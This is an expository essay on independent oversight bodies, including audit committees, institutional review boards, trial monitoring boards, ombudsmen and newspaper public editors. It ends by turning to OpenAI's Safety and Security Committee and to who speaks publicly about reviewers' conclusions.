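Enron also paid its auditor about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress has since banned audit firms from selling many other services to companies they audit, and under Rule 10A-3 the audit committee, not management, sets the audit fee. A manager who dislikes a tough auditor can no longer simply replace the firm. However, the company still pays the auditor, and it pays the directors on the committee too. Giving these decisions to independent directors also cannot remove the bias that auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment showed merely because they were told they worked for the company.

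### Which parts depend on the law

The threat of a bad opinion works largely because listed companies must file audited accounts. Without that duty, a company that disliked its auditor's conclusion could dismiss the auditor and publish nothing, and its managers would have less reason to be open.

Another SEC rule makes it unlawful for an auditor to breach specified independence requirements, including limits on other services. In *Arthur Young*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the SEC or a private litigant could obtain the auditor's working papers, so an auditor knows that somebody may later compare its opinion with the evidence. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify a false report.

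The audit committee's own report carries less risk. Under Item 407, it does not count as "filed" with the SEC, which removes one of the main grounds for suing over misleading filings, though the general ban on fraud still applies. A member whom the company names as its financial expert takes on no extra liability as a result. The SEC intended these protections to keep good people willing to serve. The protections also mean that a committee risks little by publishing a report with almost no information. Still, the members whom Cunningham and colleagues interviewed at companies with minimal disclosure cited lawsuits as a reason not to write a fuller one.

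Any organisation can adopt other features without a statute. It can leave public presentations to its managers, have its overseers issue a report in the same form every time with their names printed under it, and give the overseers their own advisers and a confidential line for complaints. The managers or directors who grant these arrangements can usually withdraw them. A listed company that took away its audit committee's budget would put its stock exchange listing at risk, but a private company that did the same to a voluntary committee might face only a resignation.

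## Institutional review boards and trial monitoring boards

In the United States, a company may not test an experimental drug or device on people until an institutional review board (IRB) has approved the study. Voluntary committees usually lack this kind of power. Congress first required such boards in 1974, for research with federal health funding. As GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) recounts, Congress acted after the syphilis study at Tuskegee, in which government researchers followed hundreds of Black men and did not offer penicillin to those who had the disease until the press exposed the study.

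Once a trial begins, a data and safety monitoring board may also watch its results. Neither this board nor the institutional review board is responsible for promoting the study, but companies and universities sometimes cite a board's work as if it were an endorsement.

### What an approval covers

Suppose a company wants to try a new painkiller on 200 patients at a university hospital. The hospital's IRB has at least five members, including at least one scientist and one non-scientist, and they read the study plan, or protocol. Before approving it, they must determine that:

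- the study keeps the risks to participants to a minimum;
- those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of what the study might teach;
- the researchers will seek informed consent;
- the study protects participants' privacy and the confidentiality of their data.

An institutional review board can require changes to a study or refuse to approve it, and it must review each study again at least once a year. Kutz (2009) set out these rules for Congress on GAO's behalf in *Human Subjects Research*.

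Approval does not mean that the painkiller works, which the trial is meant to find out, or that it is safe. A board can properly approve a dangerous cancer trial if the patients have few alternatives and understand the risk. Approval does not vouch for the company either, because board members work largely from documents that the company and its researchers supply. Under federal rules, boards should also ignore the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, such as effects on public policy, as *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* points out. A member who thinks the country already takes too many painkillers should therefore set that view aside when voting on this trial.

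An ethics board's approval of a trial means only that the study met the conditions for enrolling people, but if the company later advertises that approval, many readers will take it as praise for the drug.

### Conflicted members and the one-way veto

Federal rules deal with conflicts of interest by keeping members out of particular decisions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a member with a conflicting interest in a study may take no part in reviewing it, except to provide information that the board requests. A cardiologist who helped design a heart trial may understand its risks better than the other members do, so the board can question her and then decide without her. Every board must also have at least one member who has no other connection to the institution and no close family connected to it, although GAO notes that this member need not be present for a vote.

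GAO's examples of conflicts include a member who reviews a study by someone he is close to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended that institutions and boards decide for themselves what counts as a conflicting interest. A board could therefore decide that a member who has publicly praised a treatment should not vote on it, but the federal rule does not mention public statements.

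Another rule protects the board from its own institution. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* lets the institution's officials block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. The FDA's version, eCFR's *Review by institution*, uses nearly the same words. In the painkiller example, the hospital's director can cancel an approved trial because it costs too much or because she thinks the board was too lenient, but she cannot start a trial that the board has refused to approve, however much money the hospital stands to lose.

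This one-way veto gives an IRB the binding power that Axon's ethics board lacked when the company ignored its vote. It also makes the institution responsible for its own decision. Since the director was free to refuse an approved trial, she can't defend running it by saying that the board made her. She can also explain to the public why the hospital went ahead, rather than asking the board to explain it.

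However, a company that dislikes one board's decision may be able to avoid its veto by finding a more agreeable board, because both rules require approval from "an IRB" and don't specify which one.

### Keeping business development out of ethics review

The organisation that runs a board can have a conflict of interest even if no board member does. A university wants research grants, and a commercial review company wants fees from the sponsors whose studies it reviews. GAO found no federal requirement that boards manage such organisational conflicts.

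Accreditation partly fills the gap. AAHRPP, an American association that accredits research protection programmes, requires organisations to separate business interests from ethics review. Its *Element II.1.C* bars people responsible for business development from serving on the board or running its daily work. At a university, this excludes the vice president for research and any dean who raises research money. At a commercial review company, senior officers who bring in business should not even sort incoming protocols, and board members should not own company shares. The ban on shares is stricter than the rule for American audit committees.

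AAHRPP's *Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* says that a policy on members' conflicts of interest should prevent those conflicts from competing with the duty to protect participants or from "compromising the credibility of the review process". Such a policy therefore covers the appearance of independence as well as independence itself.

Element II.1.C comes close to separating reviewers from spokespeople because it restricts what jobs reviewers hold, and persuading donors and sponsors is a large part of a research dean's job. But it doesn't restrict what reviewers say, so a board member with no business role could still praise a trial in the hospital's press release.

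GAO asked 11 boards in detail how they handled these conflicts, and 10 had some procedure. Some commercial boards keep members from seeing the company's finances and investors from seeing the protocols. Where the company also sells advice on trial design, some separate the advisers from the reviewers. These are sensible precautions, but some experts told GAO there was no evidence that they led to more ethical decisions.

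### What members admit about their conflicts

The rule on conflicted members works only if they disclose their conflicts and then stand aside. To find out whether they do, Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues surveyed a random sample of 893 IRB members at 100 academic institutions for *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006), and 67% responded. Over the previous year, 36% of members had had at least one tie to industry, such as consulting or paid speaking. About 15% said that their board had considered a study sponsored by a company they had ties to, or by a competitor of that company. Of the 62 voting members in that position, about a third had voted on such a study at least occasionally, and 19% said they always did.

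Board chairs seem to have known little about this. The Harvard Gazette (2009) reported on a later survey in which every chair who had recently dealt with a conflict said that no conflicted member had ever voted. The two surveys covered different people and years, so some of these chairs may have been right about their own boards. Campbell concluded that many chairs had no idea how their members behaved.

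He and his colleagues repeated the members' survey in 2014 with nearly 500 people. Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015) gives the results:

| What IRB members reported | First survey | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Received payment for serving on a company's speakers' bureau | 14% | 4% |
| Received payment for attending meetings or conferences | 16% | 9% |
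| Disclosed their conflict to the board (members with conflicts) | 55% | 80% |
| Always left the room during the discussion (members with conflicts) | 38% | 68% |
| Did not know whether their board had a policy on conflicts | 41% | 32% |

A speakers' bureau is a group of experts whom a company pays to give talks, often about its products. Its members are fairly literally spokespersons, so the fall from 14% to 4% suggests that far fewer people were reviewing research while speaking for industry. The overall share of board members with industry ties hardly changed. The researchers welcomed this because it meant boards had not driven out members whose industry-funded research might give them useful knowledge.

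Recusal improved less. A quarter of members with conflicts had still voted on a study where they had one, and the drop since the first survey was small enough to be due to chance. These figures are probably too low, since a member who hides a conflict from the board may also hide it from a researcher. One of the 11 boards in GAO's sample checks a public register of drug and device companies' payments to doctors, rather than relying on its members' word.

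When the 2014 survey asked members what kinds of bias they had noticed in how colleagues presented studies, 14% reported a bias against industry and 8% a bias in its favour. A rule that covers only financial ties would miss most of the bias against industry.

### An undercover test with a fictitious device

GAO tested whether review boards would notice a bad study by sending a fictitious, deliberately vague protocol to three commercial boards. Its investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a false CV and a counterfeit medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched examples of significant-risk products in FDA guidance.

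One board unanimously approved the protocol after minor edits, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". GAO's investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device. The board accepted this as a reason to skip further risk assessment, although a search of the FDA's online database would have shown no clearance. It never asked for proof of the animal studies mentioned in the protocol. The second board did ask, and the third wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. The investigators could not answer the two boards' questions and withdrew. A member of the third board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

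Three boards are too few to estimate how often boards fail, and GAO had chosen boards that required little initial paperwork. But the test has an advantage over most evidence about overseers, because the investigators knew the right answer in advance. It also showed the gap in the one-way veto, since a real company could have used the single approval to begin testing on patients even though two other boards found the plan badly deficient. None of the three questioned the researcher's credentials, so even a careful board's approval would have been poor evidence that he was a real doctor.

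ProPublica identified the approving board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast said in a statement that it had wrongly believed its members' professional credentials protected the system. According to GAO's 2023 report, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

GAO also invented a review board, registered it online with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and advertised it as "HHS approved" with the promise "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The fake device company also obtained an HHS "assurance", essentially an organisation's own declaration that it will follow the rules on human research. HHS had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and applications a month, and did not check whether the information was true.

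HHS officials told GAO that the assurance process offered no meaningful protection against this kind of manipulation. But staff at one of the boards that turned down the device said the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible, although HHS had only recorded a form. HHS has since added notices to its web pages saying that neither registration nor an assurance means it has evaluated a board's competence.

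### The growth of commercial boards

These weaknesses matter more now because sponsors use outside boards more. Independent boards are not affiliated with the organisations that conduct or sponsor research. According to GAO, they reviewed 25% of American research on experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although they make up only about 2% of all boards. Two companies with private equity backing, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the research that independent boards reviewed in 2021, or roughly 44% of all research on experimental drugs. Pandemic restrictions at universities and hospitals may have inflated the 2021 figures.

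A commercial board earns more if sponsors hire it again. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks.

A fast review is weak evidence of a careless one, though. Independent boards often meet every week and pay their members and staff, whereas university boards rely on volunteers with other jobs. University boards also sometimes try to improve a study's design as well as protect its participants. They, too, work for institutions that want the research money. It is unclear which kind of board protects people better, because the federal agencies had never assessed how effective either kind was.

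The agencies also inspect few boards. GAO reported in 2023 that the United States had about 2,300 active boards. The responsible HHS office aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA had averaged 133 inspections annually. In 2024, the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research the agency regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. GAO reported that by December 2025 the FDA planned to inspect high-volume independent boards at least once every five years.

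### Earlier reviews as a defence: the Markingson case

In 2004 Dan Markingson died by suicide while taking part in a trial of antipsychotic drugs at the University of Minnesota. The drug company AstraZeneca funded the trial, and the head of the university's psychiatry department was one of the investigators, according to the Star Tribune's *Legislative auditor says U should suspend psychiatric drug trials* (2015). Markingson had faced commitment to a state psychiatric hospital if he did not cooperate with his treatment plan, so it was doubtful that he could refuse freely. *from Minnesota* (1boringoldman, 2015) reproduces an official finding that he was "extraordinarily vulnerable" when his doctor recruited him. His mother warned repeatedly that he was not improving.

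Critics pressed the university about the case for more than a decade, and it defended itself partly by citing earlier reviews. In March 2015 James Nobles, the state's Legislative Auditor, concluded that the university had made misleading statements about how thorough those reviews were, the Minnesota Daily reported. The Attorney General's office, one of the reviewers the university had cited, confirmed that it had not cleared the university, according to the Scientific American blog post *Minnesota Attorney General Confirms They Did Not Exonerate UMN in Markingson Death*.

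Earlier reviews can mislead in this way even if every reviewer was honest. Suppose a medical licensing board considers revoking a doctor's licence and decides the evidence is too weak. His hospital can truthfully say that the board reviewed the case and took no action, and most listeners will conclude he did nothing wrong. If a court then dismisses a lawsuit on a technicality, the hospital can cite two reviews, although neither the board nor the court considered whether the patient had been free to refuse. A reviewer can prevent some of this by stating the question it examined and correcting anyone who cites its answer as the answer to a different one.

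Nobles found that the university had ignored "serious ethical issues" and failed to protect Markingson adequately, according to MPR News' *Legislative auditor blasts U over ethics, conflicts in drug trial patient's suicide* (2015). He also wrote that it was impossible to know whether the trial had contributed to the suicide. This is a good model for a finding because it severely criticizes the university's conduct without claiming a cause that the evidence could not establish. He recommended that the university suspend new psychiatric drug trials until it fixed its lapses. The university's president, Eric Kaler, suspended enrolment in some of these trials, CBS News (2015) reported.

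Weeks earlier, an outside review through AAHRPP had found some of the university's research subjects "susceptible to risks that otherwise would be avoidable", according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The Markingson Files* (2015). In a follow-up that June, the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor found no other deaths in the psychiatry department's industry-sponsored studies, but judged that some researchers had not adequately reported adverse events. Once an IRB has approved a study, it depends heavily on the researchers to report what goes wrong.

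### Why monitoring boards say so little

A data and safety monitoring board has better information than an IRB, because it sees results as they arrive. In many trials neither the participants nor their doctors know who is receiving the treatment and who is receiving a placebo, but the monitoring board can compare the two groups. It normally tells the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

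Suppose a vaccine trial has two groups of 15,000 people, and after two months the board sees 20 infections in the vaccine group and 60 in the placebo group. If the board announced this, participants who suspected they had received the placebo might leave to get vaccinated elsewhere. The trial might then never show how long protection lasts or whether the vaccine has rare side effects. The board therefore recommends that the trial continue and keeps the numbers confidential.

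Outsiders learn little from that recommendation, because the board would give the same one if the results were disappointing but still uncertain. But a monitoring board stays quiet about both good and bad interim results, unlike a committee that praises only the launches it likes. Participants can also understand and accept the reason for this silence before they enrol.

### AstraZeneca's announcement in March 2021

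On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic disease and 100% effective against severe disease in a trial of more than 32,000 volunteers. Later that day, the trial's monitoring board told the company and two US agencies that the announcement might contain outdated information, according to Live Science's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine data may be outdated, US safety board says*.

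One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the objection public soon after midnight. In a statement that Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data* reproduces in part, the institute warned of "an incomplete view of the efficacy data" and urged the company to work with the board on correct figures. By Tuesday afternoon The New York Times had obtained the board's letter. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reports that the letter put efficacy at 69–74%.

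The gap is larger when expressed as a difference in risk. If a vaccine is 79% effective, vaccinated people have 21 cases for every 100 in an equally large unvaccinated group. The board's range implies 26 to 31 cases, so the risk remaining after vaccination was about a quarter to a half higher than the company had suggested. The vaccine was still good on either set of figures, and CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reported that Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, said so.

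There was a case for settling the matter privately. AstraZeneca said its figures came from an interim analysis and agreed to work with the board. American regulators would have examined the full data before authorising the vaccine, and a public dispute could frighten people away from a vaccine that worked.

The case for speaking was stronger. AstraZeneca had already published an efficacy figure of 79%, so silence on that point no longer protected the trial. The board had seen newer data that pointed to a lower figure. Other countries were already using the vaccine, and people there were deciding whether to take it. Anyone who knew an independent board was monitoring the trial could also have assumed the board accepted the 79%. A board should speak when a company makes a public claim about results the board has seen, the board's evidence materially contradicts the claim, and people may act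 on the claim before the company corrects it.

The board sent its objection to AstraZeneca and to government agencies, and an agency with its own duty to the public published the objection. The board could therefore challenge the announcement without publicly criticizing the company itself or campaigning for or against the vaccine.

The agency's statement was too vague, however. As Gale (2021) noted, the institute did not elaborate, so for much of Tuesday the public knew that 79% might be wrong but not whether the right figure was 75% or 45%. Giving the right figure alongside the 79%, with the dates of the data behind each, would have been more useful and probably less alarming. According to ContagionLive, the board's letter also accused AstraZeneca of deliberately misleading the public, though those may not be the board's words. Trial data can show that a figure is out of date, but not why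 a company chose it.

Later that week AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis that put efficacy at 76%, lower than the figure it first announced and slightly above the board's range.

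## Ombudsmen

AstraZeneca's monitoring board took its objection to the company and to two government agencies, and one of those agencies told the public. An ombudsman, who hears complaints about an organisation, often has no one else to make her concerns public. Whether she may speak publicly depends on which of three jobs she holds. A classical ombudsman investigates complaints against public authorities and publishes the results. An organisational ombuds (now the profession's usual spelling) helps an employer's staff in confidence. A news ombudsman is paid by a newspaper to criticise it in its own pages.

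### What each kind of ombudsman may say

Suppose a city wrongly refuses a disabled man a parking permit and ignores his letters, and he complains to a classical ombudsman. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, adopted its *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* in 2019. The principles would give the ombudsman a legally enforceable right to see the city's files and to demand an answer to her recommendations. They don't mention a power to order the city to issue the permit. Much of her influence therefore comes from publicity, and the principles require her to report to parliament at least once a year and to make her reports public.

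The same principles protect her from the people she criticises. She takes no instructions from any authority, may not do other work incompatible with her independence or impartiality, and preferably serves a single term of at least seven years. She may find for or against the city, and a decision to clear it after an investigation is still a finding, even if it pleases the city. In May 2026 the world association of public-sector ombudsmen adopted an ethics guide asking its members to be objective arbiters and not advocates for one side, according to Ombuds Blog's *International Ombudsman Institute Adopts Ethical Principles Guide* (2026).

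An organisational ombuds has almost none of these powers. Rowe and MacAllister (2025), in *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds*, explain that she conducts no formal investigations, makes no management decisions and keeps no identifiable case records. If an engineer tells her that his manager hides bad test results, she can help him work out what to do. With his permission, she can speak to someone who can fix the problem. She can also warn senior managers about a pattern without revealing who described it. She knows only what people choose to tell her, so she can say very little in public about any case.

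| Type | Where the information comes from | Main power | What the ombudsman says in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Complaints, and a legal right to files and witnesses | Recommending a remedy | Findings about named authorities |
| Organisational | Whatever visitors decide to share | Helping visitors and quietly warning managers | Facts about the office, and anonymous trends |
| News | Readers' complaints, and interviews with the newsroom | Publishing a column | Criticism of named articles |

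One office can do several of these jobs if it keeps them apart. The World Bank Group set up its Compliance Advisor Ombudsman in 1999 to take complaints from people affected by projects that the group's private-sector arms had financed or insured. The office could help villagers and a company negotiate a settlement, investigate whether the lenders had followed their own environmental and social rules, or advise the lenders on wider lessons. Villagers will speak frankly in a negotiation only if they trust that their words will stay out of a published investigation, so the office needs separate staff and files for negotiations and investigations.

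Advice is harder to separate from investigation. If the office helps to design a policy on resettling families and later investigates a project that followed it, the office is partly judging its own work. Similarly, Rowe and MacAllister say that an organisational ombuds can offer managers options, but warn that people may see her as the "owner" of a new policy if she writes the definitive draft.

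### Why an organisational ombuds does not defend the employer

The International Ombuds Association (IOA), the professional body for organisational ombuds, overhauled its standards in 2022 and began revising their wording in 2025. International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) prints the existing standards beside the proposed ones. Under the existing text:

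- An ombuds must be independent in appearance as well as in decisions. She reports to the highest authority possible and manages her own staff and budget.
- She must be impartial, with nothing to gain or lose from the outcome of a matter. She promotes fair processes but advocates for nobody.
- She works informally, takes no part in disciplinary or grievance procedures, and sees only people who come voluntarily.
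- She keeps visitors' identities and conversations confidential, with narrow exceptions such as an imminent risk of serious harm.

The existing standards also bar her from any other position that compromises her independence, or that people could reasonably perceive as compromising it. If she has other duties, she must say clearly when she is acting as the ombuds and when she is not. The January proposals shortened this rule to a requirement that other duties not interfere with her work or her adherence to the standards. The warning about perceptions moved to a guidance document, the International Ombuds Association's *Draft Compendium Document* (2026), which says it is not binding. That guidance lets an ombuds sit on a company committee only as a non-voting adviser.

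The proposals were firmer than the existing text on public statements, stating that an ombuds programme is "not authorized to act, speak, or accept formal notice" for the organisation. Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026) reports that the June draft also required employers to adopt the standards whole or not claim to follow them. The IOA asked its members for final comments by 16 July.

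The legal idea of "notice" explains much of the ban on speaking for the company. If an employee reports harassment to someone with the authority to deal with it, a court may treat the company as having learned of it, and the company then has to respond. American courts and regulators generally accept that talking to a properly structured ombuds office does not put the company on notice, but an ombuds who represents the company in public starts to look like its agent. Rowe and MacAllister cite another ombuds, Noorbakhsh, who argued that colleagues who formally represented their organisation could constantly face requests for their records and could not keep confidences. Courts already differ in how far they protect those confidences. In February 2026 the American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* urged every state to pass a model law on organisational ombuds, including rules on confidentiality.

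Suppose a newspaper reports that engineers at an AI company lost promotions after raising safety concerns, and the company's ombuds tells the reporter that the company treats its people fairly. An engineer who thinks he lost a promotion this way and had planned to see her may well cancel, because she has rejected his account before hearing it. If she says instead that nobody has brought her such a complaint, every manager learns something about what her visitors have told her. When she then declines to comment on the next accusation, those managers can guess that somebody has come forward.

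An ombuds who loses her visitors has no other source of information, because she cannot investigate and nobody has to talk to her, whereas a safety committee that lost the trust of staff could still demand test results. Rowe and MacAllister argue from the logic of the role and from experience. They do not count how many visitors an ombuds loses by publicly defending her employer, though that number would be useful.

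The standards still allow an ombuds to give non-confidential information about her programme in any appropriate forum, and to share trends that don't identify anyone. She could tell the newspaper that 140 people used her office last year and that a fifth of them were worried about release deadlines. The company might dislike this, but a visitor would have no reason to feel betrayed.

### News ombudsmen, or critics on the payroll

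News ombudsmen are the closest test of whether a person can review an employer and also appear in public under its name. Meta's Oversight Board also publicly criticises the company that funds it, but a news ombudsman usually works in the newspaper's own building and often used to edit the paper.

The idea spread in 1967, after A. H. Raskin of The New York Times proposed that newspapers set up a "Department of Internal Criticism". Zagoria's *Press Ombudsmen* (1986) recounts that the editor of the Louisville Courier-Journal read Raskin's article and began looking for an ombudsman the next day. By the mid-1980s, North America had about 40 newspaper ombudsmen. Newspapers had a commercial reason to want ombudsmen, since they were losing readers' trust. *Addressing the error of our ways in metajournalistic discourse*, a later history, treats the rise of ombudsmen as an industry-wide response to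 crises of truth and credibility.

Ben Bagdikian left his job as ombudsman of The Washington Post in 1972, after less than a year. According to the Ryerson Review of Journalism, he had written about Black employees who felt that the paper discriminated against them, and had said at a Harvard seminar that boycotts would make newspapers listen to the public. Some of his more critical columns never ran. The Post later hired outsiders on fixed contracts that it could not renew. Zagoria, who held one of these contracts, thought that this made ombudsmen less tempted to go easy on management in the hope of another term.

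The Toronto Star had its ombudsman, Rod Goodman, take readers' complaints about the paper and, for years, also represent it before the Ontario Press Council, which heard complaints against newspapers. He gave up the second job around 1988. He told the Ryerson Review that it was "sort of hypocritical" to defend the Star in a case where he believed it was partly wrong. A reader who took a complaint from Goodman to the council would have met him again there as the paper's advocate. Nobody seems to have accused him of dishonesty, and he noticed the problem himself.

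Most ombudsmen faced a milder version of this conflict, because explaining how a newspaper works easily turns into excusing it. Barry Mullin of The Winnipeg Free Press said that an ombudsman becomes "an apologist for some of the failings of the newspaper". Clark Hoyt, who later held the job at The New York Times, told Poynter (2021) that he worked for the public but often found himself explaining the institution's values to them.

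### Accountability or public relations?

Ettema and Glasser asked ombudsmen this question in *Public Accountability or Public Relations?* (1987) and concluded that even they could not define their job unambiguously. A 1985 University of Minnesota census, which Zagoria describes, shows the same confusion. Most ombudsmen agreed that they should be neutral between the paper and its readers, and just as many agreed that their final loyalty was to the readers. Neither view makes them spokespersons for the paper, but an ombudsman can't fully live up to both.

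The subjects ombudsmen choose may matter more than where they believe their loyalty lies. Glasser told the Ryerson Review that their criticism was very limited and concentrated on reporters' conduct, while deeper questions about management went unasked. An ombudsman could be candid about a misquotation and never mention that the owner had cut the reporting staff by half. Readers who saw regular, honest criticism might then assume that someone was examining the whole paper.

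The American Journalism Review reported that studies by a researcher named Nemeth had found that ombudsmen were widely seen as their employers' public relations agents. Kenneth Starck, a former head of a journalism school, told The Christian Science Monitor that some ombudsmen did public relations more than they represented the public.

Zagoria answered that the column itself proved the job was not just a public relations gambit, because it showed that a paper could take criticism and even pay for it. This defence is reasonable, though a paper that advertises how well it takes criticism is also doing public relations. The content of the columns is better evidence, because it includes criticism that a publicist would have had little reason to write. In 1985, for example, the Sacramento Bee asked public figures to endorse the paper in advertisements. Its ombudsman, Art Nauman, condemned the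 practice at length and pointed out that the Bee had just run a cartoon savaging the politician Geraldine Ferraro for endorsing a soft drink.

Some evidence suggests that ombudsmen increase readers' trust. The European Journalism Observatory's *The Mediators* says that several American studies found ombudsmen had a positive effect on papers' credibility and overall quality. Zagoria mentions a survey for the American Society of Newspaper Editors in which readers found papers with ombudsmen more credible.

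But the papers that hired ombudsmen were unusual. The Christian Science Monitor counted about 40 American ombudsmen when the country had roughly 1,550 daily papers, so fewer than 3% of papers had one. The European Journalism Observatory put the share of American newspaper readers whose paper had one at 38%. The figures may come from different years, but the gap is so wide that most of these papers must have been large, with more reporters and more editors to catch mistakes. Readers might have trusted them more even without an ombudsman. A convincing study would compare the change in trust at papers that appointed an ombudsman with the change over the same period at similar papers that did not.

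### The public editor of The New York Times, 2003 to 2017

The New York Times resisted appointing an ombudsman until 2003, when it discovered that a reporter, Jayson Blair, had made up details in several articles. The two top editors resigned, and the paper created a "public editor". Six people held the post over 14 years, and Robinson (2017) interviewed all of them for *The Public Editor's Club at The New York Times*.

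Daniel Okrent, the first public editor of The New York Times, insisted on a term that the paper could not renew, so that he could tell readers in his first column when his last would appear. At the paper, only a copy editor he had approved saw his columns before they were printed. The Times could fire him, but he thought that would embarrass it too much. The contract of Clark Hoyt, a later public editor, allowed the paper to dismiss him only for doing no work or for breaking its written ethics rules. Hoyt showed drafts to the people he wrote about. He said that this caught a few errors and sometimes changed his wording, but never a basic judgement.

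Terms like these reduced the usual financial pressure, but the public editors still had to face their colleagues. Barney Calame, the second, examined a 2005 article about a teenager who had performed on pornographic webcams. People in the newsroom thought it might win a Pulitzer Prize, and Calame asked himself whether he wanted to be the one to take it down. Bill Keller, the executive editor, also attacked him in emails and in an interview with a media critic at another paper. Calame said this made him "pull back", and he later thought his first column had been a little soft. When it came out that the reporter had paid the young man $2,000, Calame reported the controversy in detail. He had already retired from a long career at The Wall Street Journal and did not expect the Times to try to silence him, so the softening is hard to attribute to money or ambition and looks more like the familiarity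 threat in the auditors' list.

Other public editors met open resistance. Arthur Brisbane spent hours with a reporter and two editors over a 2011 article on shale gas, and said they would not concede a single flaw. He published the editors' rebuttal, which accused him of getting many facts wrong. The reporter told Robinson that Brisbane had made up his mind before the meeting. In 2017 the executive editor, Dean Baquet, dismissed a column by Liz Spayd, the last public editor, as "typing". These disputes were unpleasant, but readers could see both sides and could hardly have mistaken the public editor for a company spokesperson.

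Spayd did vouch for the paper once, on Tucker Carlson's Fox News programme. She agreed with him that Times reporters should not be posting anti-Trump remarks on Twitter but, as she remembered it, also told viewers that the vast majority of Times journalists had the highest integrity. Conservatives sent her many messages praising her candour, while other people were angry that she had gone on the show. Her praise for the journalists was probably more persuasive because she had conceded a fault in the same interview and had a public record of finding others. Listeners had good reason to think that she was not like committee B in the earlier example. But she was vouching for the character of a whole newsroom, most of whose work she could never have examined, and the people who wrote to her were not a fair sample of Carlson's audience.

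### Why the Times ended the post

On 31 May 2017 the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., announced that Spayd would leave that Friday and that nobody would replace her. CNN's *New York Times eliminating public editor role* (2017) quotes his memo, which argued that social media followers and online readers together now served as a "modern watchdog", more vigilant and forceful than one person could be. The paper also opened a Reader Center to respond to complaints and questions, and expanded commenting from about a tenth of its articles to nearly all, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is eliminating the position of public editor* (2017).

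Sulzberger was right that a million readers will find more mistakes than one columnist, but they can't find out how the mistakes happened. HuffPost pointed out that editors may not return an outside reporter's calls, whereas the public editor could wait outside an editor's office, and management usually answered because refusing would have looked bad. The Reader Center did not take over this role either. Its staff did useful work answering readers, but they did it as spokespeople for the paper.

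Okrent told the Columbia Journalism Review (2017) that enemies of The New York Times would call its decision to eliminate the public editor cowardice. Some reports blamed the budget, since the paper was cutting other jobs at the time. iMediaEthics' *No More Public Editor at NYTimes, Liz Spayd Out* doubted that, because Spayd's contract had a year left and a Reader Center would surely need more than one person. Margaret Sullivan, Spayd's predecessor, was not surprised. Fox Business' *Among the job cuts at The New York Times, the public editor* reported that she called the public editor "a burr under the saddle" for the people in charge.

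Spayd herself gave the most damaging assessment of the post. She regretted the decision to end it and called the role a sign of institutional integrity, but she could not point to any really big change at the Times that had come from a public editor's work. If she was right, the paper lost little internal discipline by ending the post. Readers lost more, because the columns had told them things about the newsroom that they could not have learned elsewhere, whether or not the editors acted on them.

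Other papers had already dropped their ombudsmen, usually to save money. Nieman Lab reported that the ombudsmen's professional organisation had only six American members, four of them in public media, down from a peak of about 35. Okrent's non-renewable term gave him less reason to please the paper, but nothing protected the post itself. The publisher could abolish it with a memo while Spayd's contract was still running. The Venice Commission wanted classical ombudsmen to be established by law, preferably in the constitution, and to have a budget that the state could not cut unless it also cut those of other institutions.

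## Who reviews and who speaks at AI companies

The New York Times could abolish its public editor with a memo because nobody outside the paper had a say. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also created its Safety and Security Committee voluntarily, but its agreements with two American states now include the committee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that elects some of its directors. Neither arrangement determines who tells the public what the overseers concluded about a new model.

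### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, six of its nine members worked for the company and would have been reviewing work they managed. The six were the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director; the chief scientist; and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). The other three were directors. The committee's first task was to evaluate the company's safety processes over 90 days and send recommendations to the full board. Outsiders had little reason to expect this group to overrule management, although the people who run such processes know them best.

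The review led to a new, independent committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. These three had belonged to the original committee, so the change mostly removed management rather than adding new reviewers.

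Accounts of the committee's power differ. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Kolter later told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025). Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, said the committee had the final say on releases. A committee with the final say could hold back a launch that management wanted, whereas one that can only request a delay leaves the decision to somebody else.

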